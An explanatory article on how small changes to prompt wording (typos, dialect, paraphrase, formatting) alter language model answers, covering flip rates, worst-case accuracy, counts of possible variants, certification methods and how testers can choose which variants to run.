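# The number of possible prompt variants and how to choose which to test

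## What prompt perturbations are and how much they change results

A prompt is the text that a person or program gives to a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People who want the same thing from a model word their prompts differently. They make typing errors, write in dialect, choose other words or leave out punctuation. Some of these differences change the model's answer even though the request is the same. Researchers call this effect prompt sensitivity, or brittleness. They usually measure it by rewriting the questions in a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and checking how often the model still answers correctly. Even a single short question has more possible wordings than anyone could test, so researchers have to choose which ones to try.

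Take the question "What is the maximum dose of ibuprofen I can take in a day?" Here are four other ways to write it.

| Change | The question afterwards |
|---|---|
| Typing error | What is the maximim dose of ibuprofen I can take in a day? |
| Dialect (Scots) | Whit's the maximum dose o ibuprofen I can tak in a day? |
| Paraphrase | How much ibuprofen am I allowed per day at most? |
| Formatting | what is the maximum dose of ibuprofen i can take in a day |

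The original question is the *base prompt*. A *perturbation* is a rule or process that changes a prompt's text, such as adding a typo or rewording a clause. A *variant* is a base prompt with one or more perturbations applied. A variant is *meaning-preserving* if it asks for the same thing and keeps all the information needed to answer, so that the correct answer stays the same. All four rows meet this definition. Deleting "in a day" would be a smaller edit than the paraphrase, but it would not preserve the meaning, because the question could then be about a single dose.

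A human reader barely notices the typo in "maximim". But before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are chunks of characters from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often a single token, but one wrong letter may split it into several fragments that rarely occurred together in the model's training text. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a maths problem that grew from 48 tokens to 63 when typing errors were added. The model's answer changed from 14, which was correct, to 4, a number that appeared in the problem.

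### Accuracy drop, flip rate and worst case

Imagine that a tester has ten medical questions and puts each one to a model in three versions. The results below are fictitious.

| Question | Base prompt | Typing error | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | right |
| 3 | right | right | right |
| 4 | right | right | right |
| 5 | right | right | wrong |
| 6 | right | wrong | right |
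| 7 | right | wrong | right |
| 8 | wrong | right | right |
| 9 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The *accuracy drop* is accuracy on the base prompts minus accuracy on their variants. Here it is zero for both perturbations. A *flip* occurs when the model answers one version of a prompt correctly and another incorrectly, and the *flip rate* is the share of prompts that flip. Questions 5 to 9 all flip, so the flip rate across the three versions is 50%. The *worst case* is the model's result on the variant it handles worst, among those the tester allows. A question passes only if the model gets both variants right, which happens for questions 1 to 4 and question 8. Worst-case accuracy is therefore 50%, against 70% on the base prompts. If question 6 is the one about ibuprofen, a person who mistypes it gets a wrong dose, even though average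 accuracy hasn't changed.

Papers define flip rates differently. *Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) counts only answers that go from right to wrong, which would give 20% in the typing-error column where the definition above gives 40%. It reports rates of 28.8% to 45.1% on 677 school maths problems after changing the names in a problem or writing "$5" as "5 dollars". The three models tested are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts). One figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's definition. Mistral-7B is reported to flip on 63.1% of the problems with rewritten numbers, so it must have solved at least that share of the originals, but Zhu and colleagues measured an accuracy of about 40% for a later version of the same model on the same benchmark. The count may include other changes of answer.

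*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) uses a looser measure that counts any change of answer, including a switch from one wrong answer to another. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano each changed about 19.5% of their answers under the same kind of perturbation, but Qwen2.5-7B lost 6 points of accuracy and GPT-4.1-Nano lost 8, so neither the share of changed answers nor the loss of accuracy can substitute for the other.

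### Real cases in which the average barely moves

The pattern in the fictitious table occurs in practice. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) previews some results from a larger study and describes an IBM software tool that applies one perturbation at a time. One perturbation swaps easily confused words, such as "their" and "there" or "of" and "off". Over 1,172 school science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark, the swap lowered accuracy by 0.85 percentage points on average, or about ten questions. Around fifty answers changed on each model. If all fifty changed between right and wrong, about thirty became wrong and about twenty became right. On a question about which of several things is not a form of precipitation, replacing the first "of" with "off" made one model switch from the right answer, wind, to snow.

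Paraphrases have the same effect on a larger scale, changing individual answers more than average accuracy. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions. Average accuracy typically moved by 0 to 5 points, but on up to 23% of the questions, the result for the original wording differed from the model's majority result across all wordings. The team set the models to choose the most probable token at every step, which removes most of the randomness from their output, so wording is the likely cause. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports no detectable change in accuracy under paraphrase for four medical imaging systems that answer questions about tissue slides, although 8 to 23% of the answers changed.

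Near-ties between possible answers probably explain much of this. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on French questions and found that right answers turned wrong mostly where the model had given its two most probable answers nearly equal probability. A near-tie can change in either direction, so it is not surprising that answers that became right offset many of those that became wrong.

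### Brittlebench and its eight models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026; latest version October 2026), by a team mostly at Meta, is a much broader test. It covers GPT-5 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic and six open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Llama and Qwen families. It uses six multiple-choice benchmarks (MMLU, ARC, GPQA, TruthfulQA, MathQA and LogiQA) on general knowledge, science, common misconceptions, maths and logic. For two of the models, it adds HumanEval, which tests code writing, and GSM8K, which tests school maths.

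The perturbations fall into four groups. Word-level changes include typing errors, missing short words, split or merged words and stray spaces. Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the prompt. Augmentation adds material such as a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanation. For paraphrasing, the team had GPT-4o reword the questions, so the results don't show whether machine paraphrases are easier for models than human ones. In the team's own checks, the meaning nearly always stayed the same.

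Average performance fell by up to about 21%. These are the drops for five of the models on the multiple-choice benchmarks, in percentage points:

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
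| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each figure is the drop under the worst perturbation in its group, and the group's average drop is considerably smaller. Claude Opus 4.5's 6.5-point drop comes from random runs of extra spaces. Its score falls 4.3 points with typing errors and 0.2 with spaces around punctuation, and its mean drop over all six word-level perturbations is 3.2. GPT-5's 9.3-point drop comes from typing errors, and its mean drop is 5.5. The typing errors are frequent, since the default setting gives every word a 50% chance of one.

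In another respect, the figures understate the worst-case drop. Romanou and colleagues pick the worst perturbation for a whole benchmark, while the worst case defined above uses the worst variant for each question. On the ten fictitious questions, their measure would show no drop.

The comparison between the two commercial models is less certain than it looks in the table. When the team resampled the six benchmarks to see how much the averages depend on the choice of benchmarks, the 95% interval for the word-level drop was 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.1 to 17.2 points for GPT-5. GPT-5's interval for paraphrases was 0.7 to 12.4 points.

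The largest change in the table probably has little to do with understanding. Putting quotation marks around the prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 43.5% to 21.9%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so the model may have been failing to produce usable answers. Something similar happened on HumanEval, where word-level changes lowered Qwen 3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% because the model copied the broken words into its code and the code no longer ran. These failures matter to anyone who needs the output, but they are weak evidence of whether someone who makes typos will get bad medical advice.

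A single perturbation also changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, including cases where only two adjacent models swapped places. The overall order mostly held. When the prompts contained no worked examples, the average rank correlation between the original and perturbed orders (1 means identical) was above 0.8 for every perturbation except padding with quotation marks (0.67) and with line breaks (0.63). A narrow lead on a leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that a model is better, though a wide lead usually survives a change of wording.

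### How much of the variation comes from wording

A benchmark score mixes two things: some questions are hard for the model, and some come out right or wrong depending on how the tester phrases them. To separate the two, Romanou and colleagues score each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong and split the variance of these scores:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

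The first part is large when some questions are reliably easy for the model and others reliably hard. The second is large when the model gets the same question right in one wording and wrong in another.

On the ten fictitious questions, 21 of the 30 answers are right, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Five questions flip between right and wrong, each with a two-to-one split, which gives a variance of 2/9. The other five have no variance, so the average variance within a question is 1/9, or about 0.11. Wording accounts for 53% of the total variance, even though accuracy is the same for every wording.

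In the real data, wording accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the open-weight models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. Because this is a share of the total, a few flipped answers can account for most of the variance in a model that is right on nearly every question. The share also depends on which perturbations are tested, and harsher ones would raise it.

The team ran each prompt only once, which they acknowledge is a further problem. Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. A single run cannot separate this randomness from the effect of wording, so the share attributed to wording is an upper bound.

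### Newer models

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are models from 2025, and direct tests of their successors are scarce. The closest is a study by Zhu and colleagues that included GPT-5.4, a 2026 model. Replacing letters with their keyboard neighbours in one word in ten lowered its accuracy over four benchmarks by 9.3 points, and swapping adjacent letters in the same proportion of words lowered it by 5.0 points. With reasoning turned up, so that the model worked through intermediate steps before answering, the drops grew to 14.7 and 8.7 points.

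Romanou and colleagues saw a slight effect in the opposite direction. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to write out its reasoning reduced the average drop from 2.8 points to 2.4. Their comparison covers more than 80,000 questions, while the GPT-5.4 figures are based on 100 per benchmark, so the claim that reasoning worsens the effect of typing errors needs a larger test. There is stronger evidence that GPT-5.4 loses several points to typing errors.

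Larger models seem somewhat less sensitive to prompt perturbations. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that sensitivity falls as models in the same series get larger. Romanou and colleagues stress that scale does not remove the problem, but their results are consistent with a modest improvement. Within Qwen 3, the drop from word-level perturbations shrinks from 9.3 points at 4 billion parameters to 7.5 at 32 billion.

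More capable models are not always more robust, though. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from four families on multi-turn scientific problems. Models with higher accuracy on the clean problems sometimes lost more under perturbation. But most of these perturbations change the content, for instance by omitting a condition or adding a false premise, and a model that fails when given a false premise may still handle a typo such as "maximim" well.

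## How many variants a single prompt has

The number of ways to write a prompt grows by multiplication. Suppose a prompt has L words, and a writer can choose among k_i acceptable options for word number i, counting the original word. If every option goes with every other, the number of versions is

k_1 × k_2 × ... × k_L

A word with three options triples the number of variants, and a word without a substitute leaves it unchanged. The number therefore grows exponentially with the length of the prompt. Ten words with three options each give 59,049 variants, and twenty give about 3.5 billion.

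The formula also works for phrases. In the question "What is the maximum dose of ibuprofen I can take in a day?", at least eight places allow four expressions each:

| Place | Options |
|---|---|
| Greeting | none; hi; hello; quick question |
| Opening | what is; what's; can you tell me; do you know |
| Limit | maximum; max; highest; largest |
| Amount | dose; dosage; amount; quantity |
| Drug | ibuprofen; the drug ibuprofen; the medicine ibuprofen; the painkiller ibuprofen |
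| Permission | can; may; could; am allowed to |
| Verb | take; have; use; swallow |
| Period | in a day; per day; a day; in 24 hours |

These choices give 4⁸ = 65,536 versions. One of them is "Quick question: do you know the largest quantity of the painkiller ibuprofen I am allowed to swallow in 24 hours?" Few people would write that, but it means the same thing. The much more natural "How much ibuprofen am I allowed per day at most?" is missing because the table keeps the parts of the sentence in a fixed order.

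Variants multiply in the same way in the longer prompts written by companies that build products on a model. These companies usually put standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message. *SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) describes a system prompt as a series of blocks, such as a role description, some examples and an output format. To get the number of possible prompts, multiply together the number of versions of each block, then multiply by the number of permitted orders. Five blocks with three versions each, in any order, give 3⁵ × 120 = 29,160 possible system prompts.

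### Adding typing errors

A typing error can occur at any character, so the number of possible errors depends on the prompt's length. If a string has n letters, all drawn from the 26 lower-case letters, a single edit can delete a letter in n ways, swap two neighbours in n − 1 ways, or replace a letter with a different one in 25n ways. It can also insert a letter in 26(n + 1) ways, because there are n + 1 positions for the new letter. The total is 53n + 25 possible edits.

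The ibuprofen question has 58 characters, including the spaces and the question mark. Treating each one as a letter gives 3,099 single edits. A few dozen of these produce the same string as another edit. For example, adding an "x" before the "x" in "maximum" gives the same result as adding one after it.

Two edits give about 3,099² / 2, or 4.8 million, strings, dividing by 2 because the order of the edits doesn't matter. Three edits give about 3,099³ / 6, or 5 billion. Some of these strings change the prompt's meaning, as when replacing two letters turns "maximum" into "minimum".

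The counts for different kinds of perturbation also multiply. Each of the 65,536 wordings has roughly 3,100 possible single typing errors, so combining eight wording choices with one typing error gives about 200 million variants of a 13-word question.

### Counts from real text

The eight rows in the table are invented, but *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) counts the variants of real film reviews from IMDB. The researchers gave each word up to eight substitutes with similar meanings and used a language model to reject those that made the text much less plausible. The median review had 10³¹ versions, and the review with the most had 10²⁷¹.

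A review has about 10³¹ possible variants if only about 33 of its words have all eight substitutes and the rest have none. IMDB reviews can run to hundreds of words, and about half of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary had no substitute.

The number of variants depends heavily on whether substitutes can themselves be replaced. Jia and colleagues allowed substitutes only for the original word. When they also linked substitutes of substitutes, 19,122 words ended up in a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Their rule is still looser than the definition of meaning-preserving used here, because it only tries to keep positive reviews positive and negative reviews negative. In one case, "The creature looked very cheesy" became "The creature seemed supremely dorky". That change is harmless in a test of sentiment, but an equally loose substitution in a medical question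 could change the right answer.

Word substitution also misses every rewording that changes a sentence's structure. The best count of those comes from machine translation. In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) asked annotators to write all correct English translations of 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, which averaged 24 words. Correct translations of the same sentence are paraphrases of one another, so counting them counts paraphrases.

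The annotators can't type billions of sentences, so they build them from parts. For a Spanish phrase meaning "the Italian prime minister Silvio Berlusconi", an annotator first enters the equivalents of "prime minister", such as "PM", "premier" and "head of government", and the software stores them as a card. The annotator then uses that card in larger patterns, such as "the Italian [prime minister]" and "the [prime minister] of Italy", which become cards too. The result is a compact network in which each path from start to end is one complete translation.

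The median number of paths from a single annotator was 1.5 million for the Arabic sentences and 5.2 million for the Chinese ones. Pooling all the annotators' work raised the medians to about 21 billion and 26 billion. Dreyer and Marcu then used software to combine parts from different annotators within one sentence, such as one person's subject with another person's verb, which raised the medians to 210 billion for Arabic and 850 billion for Chinese.

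The working method affected the count as much as the number of annotators did. Native Chinese speakers who worked from the Chinese text produced a median of 100,000 paths, while native English speakers who started from a good translation and could look at three others produced 7.8 billion. Such a count includes only the variants people thought of, so the true number is larger.

It is hard to know how much larger the true number is, but Dreyer and Marcu compared their networks with translations that other professionals had made independently. They looked for the path in each network that was closest to the independent translation. On average, the two differed by 19% of the sentence for Arabic and 34% for Chinese, measured in words that would have to be added, removed or replaced. In a 24-word sentence, that is about five and eight words. Roughly half of the differences were trivial, such as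 an optional "the" or a variant spelling, but the rest were not. Each annotator had already spent 2 to 2.5 hours on every sentence, which comes to 4 to 7.5 hours for the two or three annotators Dreyer and Marcu considered sufficient. Adding a third annotator changed the distances by no more than 1%, so more hours of the same work would probably not have closed the gap.

There is some doubt in the other direction too. At least one of three judges found 90% of the paths grammatical, but they saw only the paths closest to an actual translation. A path picked at random might well be worse.

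If the 13-word ibuprofen question had as many options per word as these sentences, it would have between one and three million wordings. This is a rough guess, since a short practical question may allow less variety than the sentences in a translation test, but it suggests that the table's count of 65,536 is too low.

### What it would cost to run them all

Assume that a model returns 100 answers per second when a tester sends many requests at once. Assume also that an answer has 200 tokens and that a million tokens cost $5, so that each answer costs a tenth of a cent. Ignoring the price of the input, running every variant of one prompt once would take this long and cost this much:

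| Variants | Number | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One typing error | 3,099 | 31 seconds | $3 |
| Eight choices of wording | 65,536 | 11 minutes | $66 |
| Two typing errors | 4.8 million | 13 hours | $4,800 |
| Eight choices of wording and one typing error | 203 million | 24 days | $203,000 |
| Three typing errors | 5 billion | 19 months | $5 million |
| Translations of the median Arabic sentence | 210 billion | 67 years | $210 million |
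| Word substitutions in the median film review | 10³¹ | 3 × 10²¹ years | $10²⁸ |

Testing every variant is sometimes practical. A tester can try every single-letter typing error in one question for $3, and in a thousand questions of the same length for about $3,100. Cheaper models won't help much with larger numbers of errors, because going from two errors to three multiplies the number of variants by about a thousand. Even if prices fell a hundredfold, testing every variant with three errors would cost about ten times as much as testing every variant with two costs now.

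A random sample can estimate the average over all the variants, and the sample does not need to grow with the number of variants. The worst case is harder to find by sampling. If one variant in a million produces a dangerous answer, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 0.1% chance of containing such a variant.

### Certifying every substitution at once

A mathematical proof can cover a whole set of variants, so none of them has to be run separately. Jia and colleagues used a method called interval bound propagation to obtain such proofs for small text classifiers, models that sort a text into one of a few categories.

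As a toy example, suppose a classifier reads the review "great film", where "good" or "fine" may replace "great" and "movie" may replace "film". That makes six versions. The classifier assigns 0.9 to "great", 0.7 to "good", 0.4 to "fine", 0.1 to "film" and −0.1 to "movie", adds the two numbers, and calls the review positive if the total is above zero. The first number is between 0.4 and 0.9 and the second is between −0.1 and 0.1, so the total must be between 0.3 and 1.0, and the classifier calls all six versions positive. For a review of 50 words with two options each, this method would add 50 intervals, whereas testing every version would mean running the classifier on about a quadrillion reviews.

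A real network needs more steps, but each one has the same form:

1. The network represents each word by a list of numbers. For every position in the list, the method records the lowest and highest value among the permitted substitutes.
2. Where a layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, the highest possible result uses the upper end of an input if its weight is positive and the lower end if its weight is negative. The lowest possible result does the reverse.
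3. Where the network applies a function that only rises, the method applies that function to both ends of the interval.
4. At the last layer, the method has an interval for the final score. If even the least favourable end gives the right category, no combination of substitutes can produce an error.

If the final interval includes wrong answers, the model may still be right on every variant, because the intervals are often wider than necessary. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, the sum of x and 1 − x is always 1. But a method that bounds the two terms separately gives each a range of 0 to 1, and therefore gives the sum a range of 0 to 2. This extra width can build up from layer to layer.

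Jia and colleagues dealt with this by changing how the model learns. Ordinary training reduces the model's error on the training examples. Their version also reduces the upper limit on the error that the intervals allow, which pushes the model towards weights for which the intervals stay narrow. The following results are for a small convolutional network, a type of model that processes a few neighbouring words at a time, on 1,000 IMDB reviews:

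| Training | Accuracy under a search for harmful substitutions | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Normal, with random variants added to the training data | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Certified training | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The search repeatedly alters and recombines versions of a review to make the model fail. It can miss harmful versions, so the accuracy it finds is an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy, while the certified accuracy is a lower limit. For the model with certified training, the two limits are nearly equal. Computing the certificates took 5 seconds, while the search took more than 3 hours. Certified training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

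The first row matters most for evaluating an existing model, because a tester usually receives a model after training. In that row, the method certified almost nothing about a small network trained normally.

The problem is worse in models with more layers. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, tried interval bounds on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They report no certified accuracy for it because the intervals widen exponentially with the number of layers and become too loose to use.

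### Certifying a vote over random substitutions

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) avoids the intervals by certifying a vote. Its method, a form of randomised smoothing, needs only the model's answers, so it works with any model architecture. It replaces each word in a text with a random choice from that word's replacement set, which holds up to 100 related words and can include the word itself. The model then classifies the altered text. After 5,000 repetitions, the most frequent category becomes the final answer.

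Now suppose that someone changes "great" to "good" in the original text. The random replacements then come from the set for "good", which has most of its words in common with the set for "great". Both originals therefore lead to largely the same collection of random texts, and the votes cannot differ by much. For each word, Ye and colleagues find the permitted synonym whose replacement set overlaps least with the word's own and record the overlap as a fraction. The largest possible change in any category's share of the vote is

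q = 1 − (overlap for word 1 × overlap for word 2 × ...)

The winning category could lose q while the runner-up gains q, so a certificate requires a lead of more than 2q. If three words have an overlap of 95% each and the others have no synonyms, q is 1 − 0.95³, or about 0.14, and the winner needs a lead of about 29 percentage points. The method adds 4.6 points to the required lead because 5,000 random texts only estimate the true vote. A vote of 90% to 10%, with its lead of 80 points, is more than enough. With twenty such words, q rises to 0.64 and the required lead exceeds 100 points, so even a unanimous vote would fail. Long reviews can still be certified because all the words in a small group of synonyms share one replacement set, so their overlap is 100% and they add nothing to q.

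The certificate is statistical, unlike an interval proof, and Ye and colleagues accept a 1% risk that it is wrong. With BERT, they certified 87.35% of the IMDB reviews they tested. On Amazon reviews, which have five categories, they certified only 24.92% with a convolutional network, compared with 14% using interval bounds.

These percentages also depend on the list of permitted synonyms. Zhao and colleagues repeated the IMDB test with the more demanding list from Jia and colleagues and a stricter statistical threshold, and the certified share fell to 69.2%. Variants outside the list have no guarantee, and neither list covers typing errors, added words or reordered sentences. Jia and colleagues note that intervals could in principle handle typing errors, but each word would then have many more versions.

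The guarantee also applies to the vote, not the model's ordinary answer. Someone who asks a chatbot about ibuprofen gets one reply to one wording. To give that person the guarantee, the service would have to put 5,000 altered versions of the question to the model each time, which would cost $5 under the assumptions above.

### Attempts to certify larger models

Research from 2025 and 2026 has extended parts of this work to larger models, with the least progress on exact proofs. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes the verification of transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, as still at a very early stage. The paper tightens the bounds for one operation inside the transformer. On six-layer models, the largest it tests, it can certify changes up to 3.6 times as large as an earlier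 method could. The task is again to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and only one word changes at a time.

In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) address text length by studying models such as Mamba, which read one token at a time and keep a running summary of fixed size. For some of these models, they prove that updating the summary adds no looseness beyond what arises within each step, and they derive certificates that take no more computation for long texts than for short ones. Long inputs are therefore not a fundamental obstacle for every architecture. Their tests use small classifiers, and the synonym substitutions in some of them follow Jia and colleagues.

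Researchers have applied voting methods to large language models, mostly for questions with a fixed set of answers. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) first has a model remove the less important words from a text, then substitutes synonyms at random, discards the versions whose meaning seems to have drifted, and takes a vote. It then certifies how many words can change without changing the result. The paper applies the method to maths word problems as well as to classification. One weakness is that the guarantee applies to the shortened text. A different wording of the original could lead the model to keep different words, and it is not clear that the guarantee would still hold.

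The closest result for everyday typing errors is by Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters under random changes, including keyboard errors and changes of format. Their certificate is weaker than the ones above because it guarantees only that the model will handle at least 90% of the random variants of a given example correctly. Depending on the model and the type of change, they could certify on average 8% to 32% of the examples, or 14% to 64% after a correction that offsets the typical effect of the perturbations inside the model. They judged each answer by the first token of the reply, so the certificates don't cover a paragraph of medical advice.

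Free-form answers are hard for voting methods because two correct replies rarely use the same words. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends smoothing to models that generate text about images, but it adds the random noise to the image and leaves text prompts as an open problem, since language has no obvious equivalent of slight image noise.

Other work certifies generated text but holds the prompt fixed. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compute limits on the probability that a model responds to a given prompt with harmful output. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, do something similar for models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Their program explores the tree of possible replies, starting with the most probable branches, and an automatic check marks each finished reply as acceptable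 or not. If the acceptable replies found so far have a total probability of 70% and the unacceptable ones 20%, the probability of an acceptable reply must lie between 70% and 80%. Such a calculation could show how likely a model is to give a wrong dose in reply to the original ibuprofen question, but the result would not apply to the version with "maximim".

None of these methods can prove that a large generative model answers correctly under all 200 million variants of the ibuprofen question. To make a claim about many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues draw prompts at random from a chosen distribution and compute the limits for each one. The result holds only for that distribution, so someone still has to decide which prompts to include and how often each kind should appear.

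## Deciding what the test must show and learning how users write

A tester who can run only a few hundred variants first has to decide what to learn from them. A test of wording can answer four different questions, and each one calls for different variants.

| Question | Variants to test |
|---|---|
| How well does the model do on average in real use? | A sample in which each kind of variation is as common as it is among real prompts |
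| How well does it do for each group of users? | Enough prompts from every group to measure that group separately |
| How often does a rare, serious failure occur? | A very large sample from real use, or a smaller one concentrated where failures are likely |
| What is the worst result any allowed variant can cause? | Variants that come from a deliberate search for failures |

A chatbot's average accuracy doesn't show how well it serves a small group of users, how often it makes a rare but dangerous mistake, or whether a particular wording triggers that mistake every time. Suppose a medical chatbot gets 95% of its questions in standard English and 5% in Scots, and answers 90% of the standard English questions correctly but only 70% of the Scots ones. Its average accuracy is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 70% = 89%. Scots speakers get wrong answers three times as often as everyone else, but they lower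 the average by only one point. The average could still be 89% if one answer in 100,000 recommended a dangerous dose, and if a search through thousands of misspellings of a question about ibuprofen found one that produced such an answer every time.

Some published tests don't answer any of the four questions well. For example, Brittlebench's default setting would put six or seven typing errors into the ibuprofen question. The results show which models best handle text full of typing errors. They don't estimate average accuracy in use, because few people type that badly, or worst-case accuracy, because the errors are random.

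### Testing in proportion to use

Software engineers had too many possible inputs to test long before language models existed. John Musa, who managed software projects at Bell Labs in the 1970s, helped develop a method that starts from an *operational profile*, a complete list of a system's tasks and the probability of each. Musa explains it in *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, published by StickyMinds, using a disguised version of a real AT&T product that forwards telephone calls. Fax calls make up 17% of the product's use, so they get 85 of the 500 test cases. For each of these, the tester chooses with equal probability among the situations that make the software behave differently, such as forwarding to a local number. Critical tasks then get extra runs.

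Musa and Williams (2014), in *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, justify the method with a calculation. A program has two tasks, A and B, and A accounts for 90% of use. Each task has ten faults, each fault takes an hour to find and fix, and the tester has ten hours. Spending five hours on each task leaves five faults in each, or 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5 when weighted by use. Spending nine hours on A and one on B leaves one fault in A and nine in B, or 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8.

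By the same arithmetic, spending ten hours on A and none on B would lower the average further, to 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1. If B stands for the Scots speakers, a tester who cares only about the average would ignore them. Testing in proportion to use is a compromise that gives them a little attention.

Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1997), in *Choosing a Testing Method to Deliver Reliability*, put the idea in mathematical form. Let Q(t) be the probability that a user enters the input t, and let f(t) be 1 if the program fails on t and 0 if it succeeds. Then

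failure rate in use = sum of Q(t) × f(t) over all inputs t

The tester can estimate this rate by drawing inputs at random with the probabilities Q and counting the failures. In their model, a program always gives the same result for the same input. A language model often doesn't, so for prompts f(t) has to be the probability of a wrong answer.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody can state Q(t) for each of the 200 million variants of the ibuprofen question. Frankl and colleagues note that such a detailed profile can't be obtained for many ordinary programs either. A tester can instead estimate how often each kind of variation occurs, such as typing errors or dialect. This coarser estimate is the *usage profile*. Its percentages need not add up to 100, because one prompt can contain both a typing error and dialect. Musa's equal probabilities within a category would also fit poorly, since some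 typing errors are much more common than others.

People send chatbots messages in sequence, so the test must also account for how one message leads to another. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) describes profiles that record how likely each step of use is to lead to each possible next step. For the chatbot, such a profile would include the chance that someone who asks about ibuprofen then writes "and for a child?", which makes no sense on its own.

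The evidence that operational profiles improve software is suggestive at best. Musa reports that customers complained of a tenth as many problems after AT&T applied the method to a switching system, but a comparison between two releases of one product cannot show what caused the improvement. Frankl and colleagues judged the case studies on both sides of the debate inconclusive. Even so, a tester needs a profile to turn results on prompt variants into an estimate of average accuracy in use.

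### Ranking perturbations by frequency, flip rate and harm

The usage profile gives the frequency of each perturbation. A common perturbation may do no damage, though, and a damaging one may be very rare, so a ranking needs more than frequency:

priority = frequency × flip rate × harm

Here is the rule with invented numbers. Every flip counts as equally harmful.

| Perturbation | Frequency | Flip rate | Harm | Priority |
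|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 12% | 2% | 1 | 0.24% |
| Dialect | 5% | 6% | 1 | 0.30% |
| Stray quotation marks | 0.1% | 10% | 1 | 0.01% |

With harm set to 1, the priority is the share of all prompts in which the perturbation changes whether the answer is right. Out of a million prompts, that is 3,000 for dialect, 2,400 for typing errors and 100 for quotation marks. Dialect ranks first and quotation marks last, even though typing errors are more than twice as common as dialect and quotation marks have the highest flip rate.

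Now suppose the harm differs. Typing errors in drug names can make the model answer about the wrong drug, so the tester gives them a harm score of 3. The quotation marks turn out to come from a hospital program that puts patients' questions in quotation marks and files the answers unread, so the tester gives them a score of 50. Dialect stays at 1. The priorities become 0.72% for typing errors, 0.50% for quotation marks and 0.30% for dialect, which moves dialect from first place to last.

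The harm scores are judgements, and in this example they determine the ranking. They also depend more on the question than on the perturbation. A typo that could cause harm in a question about doses does none in a request for a joke, so it may be better to rank combinations of perturbation and question, such as "typing errors in questions about doses".

Small differences in priority mean little. With equal harm, typing errors would rank above dialect if their true frequency were 16% instead of 12%. The flip rate is also uncertain because the test is meant to measure it, so a tester has to start with a small trial or published results and revise the ranking as new results come in. A ranking by damage should count only flips from right to wrong.

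Flip rates from one model may not apply to another. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 reward models, which score answers to guide the training of other models. On chat questions, random character errors significantly reduced 11 models' confidence in the better answer, while quotation marks and similar formatting did so for only two. A drop in confidence is not the same as a flip, but the results suggest that testers should measure sensitivity on the model people will use.

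### A minimum for small groups

Both the ranking rule and allocation by frequency can leave a small group with almost no tests. If a dialect accounts for 0.5% of prompts and the tester can run 1,000 tests, allocation by frequency gives it five. If the model gets 20% of that dialect's prompts wrong, there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that it answers all five correctly and the tester sees no problem. With 100 tests of the dialect, the estimated error rate would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

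The dialect's share of all prompts doesn't affect that margin. A group that sends 0.5% of the prompts needs about as many tests as one that sends 50% for equally precise results. Each group therefore needs a minimum number of tests. The extra tests for small groups need not distort the overall average, because the tester can weight each group's result by its true share of use.

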